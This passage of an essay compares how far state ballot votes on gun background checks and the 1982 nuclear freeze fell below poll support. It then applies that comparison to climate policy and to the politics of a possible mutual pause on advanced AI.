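Several states have held direct votes on gun background checks. In 2022 Nate Cohn of The New York Times compared four of the results, from 2014 and 2016, with the support that national polls implied in each state. The state estimates came from a model by the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and Devin Caughey. The table shows his comparison alongside the 1982 votes on a nuclear freeze.

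| Ballot measure | Support implied by polls | Yes vote | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks, Washington, 2014 | 81% | 59% | 22 |
| Background checks for ammunition, California, 2016 | 91% | 63% | 28 |
| Background checks, Maine, 2016 | 83% | 48% | 35 |
| Background checks, Nevada, 2016 | 86% | 50% | 36 |
| Nuclear freeze, New Jersey, 1982 | 72% | 66% | 6 |
| Nuclear freeze, Oregon, 1982 | 72% | 62% | 10 |
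| Nuclear freeze, Rhode Island, 1982 | 72% | 59% | 13 |
| Nuclear freeze, California, 1982 | 72% | 52% (early count) | 20 |

The gun figures come from *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* (Moore 2022), a reply to Cohn written for the media-criticism group FAIR. The New Jersey and Rhode Island results are from Ballotpedia's pages *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)* and *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons, Proposal 10*. The California count is from The Christian Science Monitor, with a quarter of the vote in. The 72% is a national average, and the freeze campaign was stronger in the North and West, where most of these states are, so their true gaps were probably somewhat larger.

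Even so, the gun measures lost far more support than the freeze did. Three of the four passed, but Nevada's passed only narrowly. Maine's failed even though its supporters spent nearly $6 million and its opponents about $1 million, according to Bangor Daily News' *Maine rejects expanded gun background checks in rebuke to Bloomberg* (2016).

Cohn took this as a warning about issue polls in general. He noted that the results closely followed the 2016 presidential vote, and he thought campaigners for gun control might have a problem with voters as well as with politicians. He also claimed that Hillary Clinton had outpolled the measures. Moore found that she hadn't in any of the four states, although the totals were close in three.

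*Polls vs. initiative results* (Mellman, 2022) attributes much of the gap between polls and votes to wording. Mellman was a pollster for the Nevada campaign, so he has some interest in defending the polls. The typical poll asked whether people supported background checks on all potential gun buyers. Nevada's ballot asked whether to amend a chapter of the state's statutes to prohibit certain transfers "except in certain circumstances". When his firm tested several legal descriptions of the same measure, support varied by 25 points.

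Polls found 89% to 95% support for labelling genetically modified food, but only 45% to 66% when they used language like that on Washington State's ballot. The ballot wording lowered support by at least 23 points before anyone had voted, and the measure lost.

During the campaign, opponents look for a flaw in the law, and according to Mellman they invent one if they have to. In Nevada they said that lending a gun to your niece on a hunting trip would make you a criminal, though the measure specifically allowed such loans. Mellman had also warned his clients that they would be in trouble if the vote became a statement of identity, because over half the electorate were gun owners, Republicans or both. Republican leaders and gun groups worked to make the vote about identity.

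Moore puts more of the blame on the polls. He says pollsters push people to give an opinion and don't measure how strongly they hold it, so answers from people who hardly care inflate the level of support. Cohn accepted that people's tendency to agree with survey questions could play a part, and added that people are more cautious about passing a law than about answering a survey.

All of these probably contributed, and the evidence doesn't show how much each one did. A poll may still be the better guide to what people want, but ballot results better show whether a popular idea can survive being put into legal wording and campaigned against.

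The freeze faced less difficulty in each respect. Rhode Island's ballot asked whether the president should propose to the Soviet Union "an immediate, mutual, and verifiable freeze", which reads much like a poll question. A yes vote took nothing away from any voter. In California on the same day, voters were rejecting strict handgun limits by almost two to one in early returns, after gun supporters spent $5 million on the campaign.

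### Climate policy

Climate policy has had majority support but low priority for decades. When the wording experiment varied Gallup's traditional question, far more people named global warming or the environment as a future threat to the world than as the country's top problem. Climate change came last in Gallup's October 2026 ratings. Federal action came late, and politicians later reversed part of it.

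People who want action on climate change have never had a demand as simple as the nuclear freeze. That action can mean a fuel tax, a rule for power stations or a subsidy for electric cars, and someone can want one of these and oppose the others, so a politician can agree with the goal but vote against every policy for reaching it.

But unlike background checks, climate policy has an intense minority on its side. *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (2018) extended the research on senators and guns, and found that Republican senators become more likely to vote for environmental protection as their elections approach. As with Democrats and guns, this happened only among senators who weren't retiring, and only where the single-issue minority was of intermediate size. On reproductive rights, which have committed minorities on both sides, elections made no difference.

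So a small group of committed voters can pull a legislator towards a popular policy as well as away from one. The pull may not last, because a senator who votes greener when an election is near will probably stop once he has won. A law also needs enough senators to feel that pressure at the same time. The study covered environmental votes in general, so it can't show that this is why climate law came late or why part of it didn't survive.

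### How AI compares

The biggest difference between AI and guns is that no group of voters as organised as the NRA, with its 4 million members, is ready to punish a senator who votes to slow AI. In Verasight's 2025 poll, strong supporters of a temporary pause outnumbered strong opponents by about seven to one. The opposition comes from companies, investors and the White House, which have money and access but few votes, and some company leaders have themselves asked for a slower pace.

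That puts AI closer to the environment, where the intense minority favours action. Even a small group of voters who cared mainly about AI safety could matter in a close state, because no group on the other side would cancel it out. Finding enough of them would be harder, because only one or two voters in a hundred name AI unprompted, and many of the most committed are fighting data centers rather than the training of more powerful models.

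Public opposition to a slowdown could still form, most likely through party identity, as in Nevada. Trump opposes a slowdown, and Republicans are already less likely than Democrats to say AI is developing too fast. If that gap widens, voters could come to see a vote on AI as a vote on Trump, and much of the Republican support for a slowdown might disappear.

Campaigners for a slowdown also lack the local organization that the nuclear freeze movement had built by 1982. The pause letter of 2023 drew just over 31,000 signatures, while the freeze petitions drew 2.3 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because the letter began as an appeal by researchers and involved no door-knocking. But the freeze spread through churches, unions and town meetings, which gave members of Congress a local reason to care. Among AI issues, only data centers have produced similar local campaigns, and voters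 backed restrictions on data centers in nearly every ballot measure on the issue in November.

The nuclear freeze was also easier to define than an AI pause. Proposals to pause AI disagree about which systems to stop, for how long and who would decide when to restart. A ballot question modelled on Rhode Island's could simply ask whether the president should propose to China an immediate, mutual and verifiable pause on the most advanced AI. Because the pause would be mutual, it would answer the objection that China would race ahead, as Forsberg's proposal did for the Soviet Union. Persuading voters that it could be verified might be harder, because most Americans don't trust China's ruling party to keep such an agreement.

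The ballot results suggest roughly how such a question might do. Data for Progress found 68% for the Sanders-Casar bill and 25% against, close to the 72% and 20% for the freeze. An advisory question that lost as much support as the freeze did, 6 to 20 points, would get 48% to 62% and would probably pass. A binding pause with pages of legal text and well-funded opposition would be more like a gun measure, and if it lost 22 to 36 points, it would get 32% to 46%.
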